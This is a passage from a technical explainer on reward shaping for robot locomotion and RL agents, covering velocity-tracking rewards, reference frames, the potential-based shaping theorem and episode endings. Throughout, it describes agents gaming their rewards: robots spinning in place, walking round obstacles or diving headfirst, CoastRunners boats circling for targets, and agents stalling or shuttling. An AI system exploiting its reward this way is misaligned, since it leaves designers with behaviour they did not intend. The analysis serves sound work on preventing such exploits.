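Suppose there is an opening 3 m to one side. Walking there at 0.5 m/s takes six seconds. During the walk, the robot's velocity is at right angles to the command, so its error is about 0.71 m/s and it earns exp(−2), or 0.14, per step, less than it earned for standing still. Once through the opening, it earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, the discounted return is about 18 for going round and about 37 for standing at the wall forever. The velocity projection would give no reward for standing or for walking sideways, only for moving forward beyond the opening, so going round would have the higher return.

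The table compares the formulas for a robot with a commanded speed (or ceiling) of 0.5 m/s and a width of 0.5 m/s.

| Reward per step | Toward the goal at 0.5 m/s | Toward it at 1 m/s | Standing still | Away from it at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity projection | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Capped projection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Projection clipped at both ends, divided by 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
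| Direction only | 1 | 1 | undefined | −1 |
| Velocity tracking | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Tracking is the only one of the five that rewards a robot for standing still, and it never goes below zero, even when the robot moves away from the goal at full speed. The reward for standing still shrinks quickly as the command grows, from 0.70 for a command of 0.3 m/s to 0.37 for 0.5 m/s and 0.02 for 1 m/s. When the command is 2 m/s, a robot that has progressed from standing still to 0.5 m/s earns about 0.0001, so it has almost no signal to learn from. A larger width strengthens this signal but also increases the reward for standing still.

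Smith and colleagues used a reward with straight slopes instead of a bell curve. It is 1 for any forward speed between the target speed and twice that, and below the target speed it falls linearly, reaching 0 when the robot moves backward at the target speed. A robot that stands still therefore earns 0.5, half the maximum. Their robot shuffled slowly backward at the start of training but was walking steadily a quarter of an hour later, so a robot can learn to walk even when it is rewarded for standing still. That reward becomes a problem when moving forward means a fall, a detour or a hard climb, because the robot could then lose it by moving.

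Some researchers object to the velocity command itself. Rudin and colleagues point out that a robot has to change speed before and after jumping a gap and should slow down or stop when in danger, but that velocity tracking penalises both. They also suspect that holding the body at a constant velocity pushes four-legged robots into a trot, even where another gait would use less energy. Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026), whose humanoid in *APEX* climbs onto platforms up to 80 cm high, argue that no fixed velocity suits a climb, because the right speed varies with the phase of the movement and the shape of the platform.

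### Frames of reference

A velocity is written as a list of numbers, one for each chosen axis. The axes of a world frame stay fixed to the floor, while those of a body frame move and turn with the robot. Sensors on a robot usually measure in the body frame, and maps and goals are usually in the world frame, so a program has to convert v and u to the same frame before multiplying them.

The robot's velocity and the unit vector u toward the goal must be expressed in the same frame, or their dot product, the reward, can have the wrong sign. Suppose the goal lies due east of a point robot, so u is (1, 0) in the world frame. When the robot faces east and drives forward at 1 m/s, its velocity in the body frame is also (1, 0), and the product is 1, which is correct. When the robot turns around and drives west at the same speed, its velocity in the body frame is still (1, 0), so it earns the full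 reward for driving directly away from the goal.

A reward can use one reference frame consistently and still reward the wrong thing. Many controllers for legged robots track a command such as "1 m/s forward" entirely in the body frame, where forward is whichever way the robot is facing. Cheng, Shi and colleagues found that a robot trained this way for parkour collects the reward by turning and walking round the obstacle. Their capped projection prevents this by measuring both the velocity and the direction to the next waypoint in the world frame, so the robot earns the reward only for moving toward the waypoint, whichever way it faces.

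They tested the difference in simulation with 256 robots on courses of increasing difficulty, scoring how far along the course the robots got on a scale from 0 to 1. On high steps, robots trained with the capped projection scored 0.99 and robots trained with body-frame tracking scored 0.14. There was no way round the steps, and the second group learned to bounce off them with their feet and walk forward again. On hurdles the scores were 0.99 and 0.90, but the second group was walking round the hurdles. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frame, because it also replaces a capped projection with a tracking reward. The detour round the hurdles is the behavior that best fits the explanation about frames, while the bouncing could just as well come from a tracking reward that doesn't penalize moving backward.

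Smith and colleagues first rewarded their robot for velocity along its own forward axis, and it learned to dive onto its head. When the body pitches nose-down, the forward axis points at the floor, so falling counts as moving forward. The hips of this robot model are about 26 cm above the ground, and an object falling freely from that height lands at 2.3 m/s, which is fast for a robot that hasn't yet learned to walk. Smith and colleagues then projected the forward velocity onto the ground plane, so that falling straight down gives no reward. They also ended the episode whenever the body tilted by more than 30°.

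The direction of travel that the corrected reward favors still turns with the robot, so the robot can earn the reward by walking in any direction. That did no harm, because the task was only to walk. When the robot was about to leave the training area, someone picked it up and turned it round, and it received a reward of 0 while its feet were off the ground.

### Commands that a robot can satisfy on the spot

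Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, trained a humanoid to cross stairs, gaps and platforms at up to 2.5 m/s using a depth camera. They describe how a robot trained on random velocity commands can learn to spin in place instead of crossing the obstacle in front of it. A command usually contains a forward speed and a turning rate, and each has its own tracking reward. In their training setup both rewards have a weight of 2 and a width of 0.5, so matching both exactly earns 4 per step. If the command is 0.5 m/s forward plus some turning rate, a robot that turns at that rate without going anywhere earns 2 for the turning and 0.74 for the forward speed. That is more than two thirds of the maximum, with no risk of falling off a platform.

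Their fix keeps the tracking reward and changes where the commands come from. Before training, a program searches the terrain for flat patches that a robot can reach, accepting a spot only if the height of the ground varies little around it. It then picks one of these patches as a goal and recomputes the commands as the robot moves:

forward speed = clip(k₁ x_g, 0, v_max)

turning rate = clip(k₂ × angle to the goal, −ω_max, ω_max)

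Here x_g is how far ahead of the robot the goal lies, the angle is zero when the robot faces the goal, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. If the goal is behind the robot, the forward command is zero and the robot has to turn. Once it faces the goal, the turning command is zero and it has to walk. If it keeps spinning past the goal, the turning command changes sign to bring it back. These commands are still in the body frame, but the robot can't satisfy them just by turning because they depend on a fixed place on the ground.

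Because the goal is normally some distance away, the robots got little practice at turning on the spot, so Zhu and colleagues gave a few of them pure turning commands on flat ground. They also added a penalty called "Don't Wait", which subtracts 0.5 per step when the forward command is above 0.3 m/s and the robot moves at less than 0.15 m/s, and more if it moves backward. With a command of 0.5 m/s, a robot standing still earns 0.74 for forward tracking, or 0.24 after the penalty, while one walking at the right speed earns 2.

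In simulations with 1,000 robots, the full method succeeded every time on large boxes and climbing platforms. With randomly drawn commands, success fell to 23.1% on the boxes and 11.7% on the platforms. Both versions succeeded every time on ramps, rough ground and gaps. Success fell only on obstacles that are hard to climb, which is what one would expect if the robots found an easier way to collect the reward. But the success rates don't show how many of the failed robots were spinning, and some may have had too little practice with tall obstacles.

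### When the robot should be free to turn

Measuring velocity in the world frame fixes the direction of travel over the ground but lets the robot's body face any way. Designers sometimes want to restrict the body's orientation too. The load-carrying four-legged robot mentioned above gets a separate reward for the cosine between its forward axis and its direction of travel, because the velocity projection alone would reward walking sideways or backward as much as walking forward.

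Freedom to turn the body can be an advantage on wheels. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Versatile Quadrupedal Skating*, fitted unpowered wheels to the feet of a four-legged robot. The wheels roll easily forward and grip sideways, so the robot stops fastest by turning its body across the direction of travel, as ice hockey players do. A policy trained with world-frame commands learned this by itself and stopped from 2 m/s in about half the time taken by a policy trained with body-frame commands.

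Wang, Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the choice of frame, but most of it probably comes from a second change to the reward. Their world-frame version also reduces the reward for tracking the turning rate when the velocity error is large, and drops it altogether beyond a threshold, so the robot can swing its body round during an emergency stop without losing reward. The two versions give identical rewards for linear velocity while the robot is braking, because a command to stop is a velocity of zero in every frame.

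In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a different problem with turning rate when they trained a 1.8 m tall humanoid to sprint. Above about 4 m/s, its alternating strides twist the torso left and right around the vertical axis. A sensor in the torso measures this twisting together with the turning rate of the whole robot, and the twisting is much larger. The policy then either slowed down to get a cleaner signal or stopped turning.

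When a robot's torso swings as it runs, a reward for tracking a turning command can give it no reason to turn. In one setup, the reward is exp(−e²/0.7²) minus a small linear penalty, where e is the error in the turning rate in radians per second. Suppose the command is 0.35 rad/s and the torso swings by 1 rad/s either way with every stride. Ignoring the penalty, a robot that turns at exactly the right average rate earns 0.46 per step on average, while one that runs straight ahead with the same swing earns 0.47. The robot would earn far more by suppressing the swing, which is part of running.

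Huang and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the turning rate at high speed. When the commanded speed is above 2 m/s, they reward the direction in which the robot travels over the ground:

r = exp(−e/0.7²) − 0.1 e, where e = 1 − (cosine of the angle between the velocity and the commanded heading)

This reward is similar to the direction-only reward, but it uses a compass direction instead of a goal and rewards speed separately. The velocity of a 70 kg body changes slowly because the sideways forces of successive footfalls largely cancel, so the direction of the velocity shows the turn and hardly any of the rocking. When the robot is heading the wrong way, the exponential is nearly flat, so the linear term −0.1e keeps some slope in the reward.

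In a simulated test, the robot had to run at 6.5 m/s while turning at 0.35 rad/s, which would trace a circle with a radius of 18.6 m. With the new reward, it ran circles with a radius of 24.2 m. With a reward for turning rate, the radius was 146.7 m, so the robot turned at about an eighth of the commanded rate. Both policies kept up a speed of about 6.5 m/s. The policy trained with the new reward leaned more than 13° into the bend, although no reward encouraged it, while the other stayed nearly upright. The physical robot also cornered at a commanded 5.5 m/s, leaning more than 25°, and a lighter version ran a straight 100 m in 14 seconds.

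## How going back and forth can earn reward

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point and earned reward for doing so.

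Suppose the reward was the distance gained toward the goal. On a circle of radius R around the start, the bicycle gets 2R closer to the goal during half of each lap and moves away again during the other half without penalty, so a lap earns 40 to 100 m of progress. Riding straight to the goal earns about three times as much per metre (a lap is 2πR long and earns 2R), so circling wasn't the best policy while the goal was still far away. But circling earned reward steadily and could go on forever, and a rider that has only just learned to balance may find a constant curve easier than steering to a particular place.

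In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) tells a version of the bicycle story in which the added reward is for balancing rather than for approaching the goal. He says that going in circles may be the best policy if turning toward the goal risks a fall. That risk matters under either reward. In his second example, a designer rewards a robot soccer player for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

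### The loop test

In both cases the agent finds a loop of moves that ends where it began and has a positive total reward. If it can repeat the loop, it can collect as much reward as time allows without getting any closer to the goal.

In an example from Klassen's slides, four positions lie in a row, with the goal after the last one. Every move earns −1 except the final move to the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage the agent, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the three forward moves between positions. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so one of each earns 1 in total. Going straight to the goal earns 106, but an agent that first goes back and forth 200 times earns 306. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward move, going back and forth once earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

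The same test works on the rewards from the previous sections. The point robot drives 1 m toward the goal at 0.2 m/s, which takes 250 steps, and then returns to its starting point at 2 m/s, which takes 25 steps. The table also includes a binary reward, which is 1 if the robot is closer to the goal than it was at the previous step and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | 1 m forward at 0.2 m/s | 1 m back at 2 m/s | Loop total | Straight 5 m at 1 m/s |
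|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| One-sided distance | 1 | 0 | +1 | 5 |
| Velocity projection | 50 | −50 | 0 | 250 |
| Projection capped at 0.5 | 50 | −50 | 0 | 125 |
| Projection clipped between −0.5 and 0.5 | 50 | −12.5 | +37.5 | 125 |
| Direction only | 250 | −25 | +225 | 250 |
| Binary, "closer than last step" | 250 | 0 | +250 | 250 |

With the binary reward, one shuttle over a single metre earns as much as the whole trip to the goal. In an episode of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, the robot can complete three shuttles and most of a fourth, earning 925, while a robot that drives to the goal finishes with 250. A robot that creeps toward the goal at 0.2 m/s and never turns back earns even more, 1,000, but runs out of time 1 m short.

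The one-sided distance reward depends on metres rather than steps, so creeping has no advantage. A robot can still exploit it by shuttling back and forth quickly. At 1 m/s in both directions, it earns 0.02 on every other step, or 10 over 1,000 steps, which is twice the reward for driving to the goal. Discounting weakens this incentive but does not remove it. With γ = 0.99, shuttling forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99²), or about 1. If arrival ends the episode and earns less than that, the best policy is to drive up to the goal and shuttle just short of it.

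A paying loop is a fault only if the loop isn't the task, as a lap through the gates is for a racing drone.

### Caps and floors

Designers often limit a progress reward so that a single large value can't upset training. Whether this is safe depends on whether they set an upper or a lower limit. Let Δ be the decrease in distance to the goal during a step, so that Δ is negative when the robot retreats. Around any loop, the values of Δ add up to zero because the robot ends at the same distance from the goal as it started.

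A cap replaces Δ with the smaller of Δ and some ceiling c. The reward for each step is then at most Δ, so the total around a loop is at most zero. For example, with a ceiling of 1 cm per step, a robot that goes forward 1 m at 1 m/s (50 steps) and returns at the same speed earns 0.5 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back. The same argument applies to the ceilings on the racing drone's and the parkour robot's rewards, and to the factor that reduces a drone's gains when its camera points away from the gate.

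A floor replaces Δ with the larger of Δ and −f, where f is the most the agent can lose in a step. Each step's reward is then at least Δ, so the total around a loop is at least zero, and it is positive if Δ falls below −f on any step. The one-sided reward is the extreme case, with f = 0. When the reward is clipped at both ends, the robot can still gain by going forward slowly enough to avoid the ceiling and back fast enough to hit the floor, which produces the +37.5 in the fifth row of the table. The wheeled-legged robot's clipped reward, which its designers phased out during training, would give it 100 on the same loop.

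Dividing by speed also lets a robot gain reward by going back and forth. The direction-only reward gives 250 per metre of approach at 0.2 m/s and subtracts only 25 per metre of retreat at 2 m/s, so approaching slowly and retreating quickly always yields a net gain. A robot that could move at only one speed would gain nothing this way.

### A reward that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to the form of the added reward, and proved which form avoids them. The designer assigns a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the task's own reward R, the extra reward

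F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the general form of potential-based shaping, and the reward d(t) − γ d(t+1) is the case where Φ = −d. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the reward R + F if and only if it is optimal with R alone.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q\*(s, a) be the best return the agent can get with the original reward after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

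where E is the average over the states s′ that might come next. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γ Φ(s′) inside the average and take it away again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Now write Q̂ for Q\* − Φ, which turns this into

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the equation for the best return with the shaped reward, so Q̂ is that best return. It differs from Q\* by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s. The action with the highest Q\* therefore also has the highest Q̂, and the shaped reward doesn't change the best policy.

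Klassen notes that adding the shaping lowers every policy's return from state s by Φ(s), not just the best policy's, so a policy that is nearly optimal with one reward is nearly optimal with the other. On choosing the potential, he points out that if Φ(s) equals the best return available from s, the best shaped return is zero everywhere and there is little left to learn. For a grid where the agent's moves succeed 80% of the time and each gives a reward of −1, he suggests setting Φ(s) to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves the trip will take.

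### What a loop earns with discounting

With γ below 1, a potential-based reward can appear to fail the loop test. If γ = 0.99, Φ = −d (the usual choice for a goal), and the point robot is 5 m away, a step toward the goal, to 4.98 m, earns 5 − 0.99 × 4.98, or about 0.07. Standing still earns 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 0.05, and the robot could collect that at every step forever. Even a step away, to 5.02 m, earns about 0.03.

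Bahrpeyma explains that the steps of a cycle may well have positive shaping rewards, but their discounted sum is the same for every policy, so looping can't raise an agent's return. For example, the point robot earns a total shaping reward of 0.05 × 100 = 5 by standing still forever, and it also earns 5 by driving to the goal or by shuttling any amount. Only the policy that drives to the goal also collects the task's own reward for arriving.

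Without discounting, the rule Parr gives is that the shaping rewards around any cycle must add up to zero. With discounting, a loop is harmless if it earns the robot no more than any other path that takes the same number of steps and ends in the same place.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) turned this comparison into a general theory in *Calculus on MDPs*. They treat the potential-based reward as the gradient of Φ, as in physics, where gravity does the same work on a hiker whichever path she takes to the summit. They call a reward conservative if it gives the same discounted total along every infinite path from the same starting state, and prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

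They also define a counterpart of the curl, which measures how far a field is from being a gradient. It takes two routes of two steps each, with the same start and end, and subtracts one total from the other. For the point robot, one route could be a step forward and a step back, and the other standing still twice. The totals are as follows.

| Reward | Forward, then back | Still, then still | Difference |
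|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based, Φ = −d | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 0 |
| Signed distance | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| One-sided distance | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

The one-sided reward differs from the form the theorem requires by the full length of a step. The signed distance reward differs by only a hundredth of that, because it leaves out the discount. Parr remarks that people who use shaping sometimes do this. The theorem then no longer applies exactly, and the reward may favour a different speed, as with the virtual pedestrians. But it doesn't make going back and forth worthwhile. Once the robot has come forward, going back loses reward now and recovers it only later, at a lower weight, so the robot would do better to stay where it is.

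Jenner and colleagues prove that the reward is conservative if the difference is zero for all such pairs of two-step routes and any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state with one more move each. An open floor meets the second condition, because left then forward ends in the same place as forward then left.

### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer adds a reward that isn't potential-based, and knows nothing about how the task works, then for some tasks the best policy with the added reward will be a bad one without it. People often overstate this result. It doesn't identify those tasks, so it doesn't show that a one-sided reward will fail in the task the designer has in mind.

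A robot on a one-way conveyor can't retreat, so it can't loop, and its one-sided reward equals the signed one at every step. Ng and colleagues allow for such cases by qualifying their result with "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Bahrpeyma adds that the result concerns extra rewards that depend only on the present state, the action and the next state, and that multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless.

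The original proof assumes the designer knows so little that a move from any state to any other might be possible, which in a grid world would include jumping from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues point out that designers usually know more than that. They may know that the task is a grid and be unsure only about the walls. Jenner and colleagues prove that even with this knowledge, potential-based shaping is the only added reward that is safe in every environment the designer hasn't ruled out, as long as the agent might be able to choose which of the possible next states it goes to.

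A reward that is not potential-based therefore needs an argument specific to the task. The argument can be that the loops are physically impossible, or that other terms in the reward subtract more than the loops add.

### When the episode ends

So far the shaping rewards have cancelled because the agent gives back each potential one step after receiving it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the end of an episode needs a special rule because no step follows to remove the last potential, which would otherwise stay in the total.

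Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what is left over. For an episode of N steps that starts in s₀ and ends in s_N,

shaped return = original return + γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions determine where and when the episode ends, so Φ(s_N) can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

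Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. His earlier proposal, setting the last shaping reward to zero, doesn't work because the same imbalance can occur in the states just before the end. The rule applies whether the episode ends at a goal or at a time limit. A state that ends one episode but not another needs a potential of zero only in the episode it ends.

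With Φ = −d, the potential is already zero at the goal, but not where a time limit ends the episode. If the point robot runs out of time 3 m from the goal, its last step earns 0 + 3 = 3. This reward for failing only brings the robot's total up to 5, the same as in every other episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this as a drawback because, if the task rewards only arrival, all episodes that miss the goal again have the same return. The paper's method leaves the final potentials as they are and gives up the guarantee.

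So one can have either the guarantee or a total that ranks failed attempts, but not both. How much this matters depends on the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, the leftover potential has a weight of 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. It would hardly affect the point robot, whose episodes last 20 seconds, but it would matter for an arm that has only 100 steps to reach its goal.

### Potentials as starting estimates

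Since the shaping doesn't change the best policy, its benefit has to come from how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, in Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose starting estimates Q(s, a) are each higher by Φ(s). If both go through the same sequence of moves, they update their estimates by the same amounts throughout.

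The proof is by induction. Suppose that the corrections have matched so far, so that the second learner's estimates are still higher by Φ(s). For a move from s to s′, the first learner's correction is proportional to

r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner has no shaping term, but its estimates for s′ and s are larger than the first learner's by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). Its correction therefore works out to the same expression as the first learner's, so the next corrections match too. The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between estimates, as most do, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to the estimate for every action in a state.

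A potential gives each state its own value, so it can guide the robot toward particular states, unlike the uniform starting estimates that Matignon and colleagues varied in their maze.

Using minus the distance as the potential can also slow the search. Wiewiora cites earlier results that starting estimates below the true values can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the task, while in tasks without randomness, estimates above the true values keep it polynomial. At the start, the point robot's best possible return from the arrival reward is 0.08, but Φ = −d amounts to a starting estimate of −5. Standing still earns 0.05, which is better than expected, so a learner may repeat it before trying anything else. Adding 5 to the potential everywhere except at the goal makes the estimates optimistic. At the start, standing still now earns 0 and a step forward earns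 about 0.02. The step that reaches the goal now carries a penalty of nearly 5, which looks alarming in a program's log but doesn't change which policy is best.

The equivalence holds for a table with one estimate per state and action. Bahrpeyma warns that the two learners may behave differently with neural networks, where correcting one estimate changes others, or with rules that depend on the absolute size of the estimates.

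### A one-sided reward that did no harm

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, used a one-sided progress reward without any sign of shuttling. A simulated seven-joint arm had to move its hand to a goal, past two pillars that it couldn't see. It had 100 steps of at most 5 cm each, and the episode ended early if the hand came within 3 cm of the goal. Leaving out the terms that concern the pillars and the smoothness of the motion, the reward at each step was

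−d(t) + λ_p max(d(t−1) − d(t), 0) − λ_t + 5 on arrival

with λ_p = 1 and λ_t = 0.05. Hao made the progress term one-sided so that it would not penalise detours around the pillars. A signed term would have tolerated them too, because the arm gets back on the way in what it loses on the way out.

On its own, the progress term has a paying loop, but the other two terms charge the arm for every step it spends on one. Suppose the hand shuttles between a near point at distance d from the goal and a far point n steps of length a farther out. The progress term pays n λ_p a per round trip. The step cost takes 2n λ_t, and the distance penalties add up to 2nd + n²a. The loop earns more than it costs only if

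λ_p > n + 2(λ_t + d)/a

The right side is smallest for the shortest loop (n = 1), the longest step (a = 0.05 m) and the closest position that doesn't end the episode (d = 0.03 m), where it equals 1 + 2 × 0.08/0.05 = 4.2. Hao's weight of 1 is well below this. At that weight, each round trip gains 0.05 and loses 0.21. Even if the loop earned a net reward, the arm would have to give up the arrival bonus of 5 to keep running it. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the loop would earn more than the bonus only if λ_p were above 7.

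Either the step penalty or the distance penalty alone would have been enough to make going back and forth unprofitable. With only the step penalty, a round trip earns 0.05 and loses 0.10. With only the distance penalty, it loses at least 0.11. With neither, the arm could earn 2.5 by going back and forth for the whole episode, which is still less than the bonus for reaching the goal. But the bonus affects the agent only after it has reached the goal, whereas both penalties apply from the first step.

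Hao's experiments fit this calculation. Hao trained 30 policies with each version of the reward and tested each policy on 50 goals. With pillars of the size used in training, the arm reached the goal without a collision 94.3% of the time with the progress term and 93.7% without it. With pillars nearly twice as thick, it did so 89.4% of the time with the term and 88.3% without it. Hao doesn't report what the arm did in the failed episodes, but failures were about as common without the progress term, so going back and forth to collect that reward can't explain many of them.

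The one-sided term was therefore harmless but close to useless. The distance penalty already pulls the arm toward the goal, and a version of the reward with only that penalty, the collision penalty and the step cost reached 95.3% on pillars of the training size. A designer who removes the distance penalty to avoid its dead ends, but keeps the one-sided term, would need to redo the calculation. In an experiment described later, a humanoid robot did shuttle back and forth at the edge of a platform.

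### A loop through targets

An agent can earn reward by going in circles even when the reward isn't based on distance. In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route, not by getting round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

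The targets were a substitute for progress. A boat that follows the route hits them one after another, so its score goes up with the distance it covers. In the lagoon, the targets come back, so the score can rise without progress. After one lap, the boat is in the same place with the same three targets in front of it and a higher score, so it can keep earning reward by repeating the lap.

DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That describes the score fairly, but making it potential-based would not have been enough to fix the agent's behavior. Under the theorem of Ng and colleagues, potential-based shaping preserves the policy that is best for the task's own reward, and OpenAI's agent had no reward for finishing. With a potential-based score alone, no policy would have been better than any other.

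Klassen's slides show how one can reward targets without a loop. In one of the grid worlds from the paper by Ng and colleagues, an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is

Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5) t/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps for the whole trip. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. A flag stays collected, so no sequence of moves brings the agent back to a state with fewer flags, and it can earn each increase only once. In CoastRunners, the reappearance of a target undoes its collection. A potential that counted collected targets would have to fall when a target came back, and the boat would lose in the lagoon whatever it had just gained there.

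## Stalling, lingering and ending the episode early

Besides running in circles, an agent may stall short of its goal, linger beside it, or learn to crash because crashing ends the episode and stops the penalties.

### A goal behind a wall

Suppose the point robot starts at the closed end of a U-shaped wall, with the goal 2 m away on the other side. The arms of the U are 3 m long and 2 m apart, and the opening is behind the robot. The shortest route is 8.4 m: 3.2 m back to the tip of one arm, 3 m forward along its outer side and 2.2 m across to the goal. The robot's straight-line distance to the goal rises to 5.1 m and doesn't drop below 2 m again until it has driven 6.4 m, which takes 320 steps. Any attempt on this route that ends before then leaves the robot farther from the goal than it started.

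With the signed distance reward and γ = 0.99, going round the wall has a discounted return of about −1.2, because the negative rewards come first and are discounted less, while standing at the wall has a return of 0. The robot arrives on the 420th step, when a reward counts for only 1.5% of its value, so the reward for arriving would have to be about 80 to make the detour the best policy.

Potential-based shaping with Φ = −d removes that obstacle. Its discounted total is 2 for both standing still forever and going round, so any arrival reward, however small, makes the detour the better policy. But a learner may still never find that policy. On the first step the robot earns 0.02 for standing still and about 0.001 for backing out, so its earliest rewards encourage it to stay at the wall. Only the arrival reward favours the detour, and the robot doesn't receive it until it has driven all 8.4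 m by accident.

An agent can stall even when no wall blocks it. In *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), simulated agents sharing narrow spaces such as a hallway stayed where they were whenever the reward for moving toward the goal was positive but smaller than the energy penalty for moving.

### Learning from pairs of attempts

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of stall in *Keeping Your Distance*. Their agents received one reward, at the end of each episode. It was 1 if the agent had come close enough to the goal and otherwise minus the remaining distance, so the highest reward was still at the goal. The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. In a maze with continuous movement, the agent learned to use a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. A simulated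 four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze failed in the same way.

Their third task had no walls. The agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels and switched them on or off to reproduce a pattern, and its distance from the goal was the number of wrong pixels. Every switch could have reduced that number. But an untrained agent switches pixels at random, which usually makes the pattern worse, so it soon learned not to switch any.

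Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start to the same goal. An attempt that misses the goal receives

r = min(0, −d + e)

where d is its final distance to the goal and e is its distance from the place where the other attempt ended. Suppose one attempt in the U-shaped wall ended at the closed end. If the second ends there too, it gets −2. If it ends 1 m farther back, it gets −3 + 1, which is also −2, so the reward no longer pulls the robot toward the wall. Level with the closed end but outside the arm, it gets about −1.2, and once it is nearer the goal than the other attempt's end point, it gets 0.

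The attempt at the wall would also get 0 if its sibling ended at least 2 m from it, and training on that attempt would teach the agent to stall again. The method therefore discards the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless that attempt reached the goal or the two ended within a chosen distance of each other. When both attempts reach the goal, both receive 1, as they would under the plain sparse reward.

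With this change, the agent solved both mazes in all five runs. The alternatives Trott and colleagues tried were less reliable. Hindsight experience replay, which treats the end point of a failed attempt as if it had been the goal, found the real goal in one of five runs in the first maze and three of five in the second. Sibling Rivalry needs matched pairs of complete attempts, which are easy to get in a simulator but harder with a physical robot.

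### Measuring distance along the route

Another option is to keep the learning method and measure progress by path distance, the length of the shortest route the robot can travel. At the closed end of the U, this distance is 8.4 m, and each step back along the route lowers it by 2 cm, so the robot now earns 0.02 for its first step out of the trap.

Measuring the distance to a goal around walls requires a map. A program divides the floor into cells, marks the blocked ones, and writes 0 in the goal's cell, 1 in its free neighbours, 2 in their unnumbered free neighbours, and so on. This is a breadth-first search, and Dijkstra's algorithm extends it to steps of unequal length. The numbers are valid only for that goal and that arrangement of walls.

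Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that most evidence for path distance comes from rewards that are not exactly potential-based, including the reward of Trott and colleagues, so it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because of the distance or the form of the reward. They compared the two distances using an exactly potential-based reward for both, and trained the agents with PPO. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by either a wall or a strip of lava, with one gap, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. It saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells. The table gives the average success rate over training, from 0 to 1, for ten runs of each version.

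| Grid and view | Arrival reward only | Plus straight-line potential | Plus path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava grid, the straight-line potential was no better than no shaping. After the first phase of training, agents without shaping seldom died there. They ran out of time, usually without having found the gap, and the path potential leads agents to the gap. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead gave a one-sided reward for reducing the straight-line distance, none of 20 runs learned either task.

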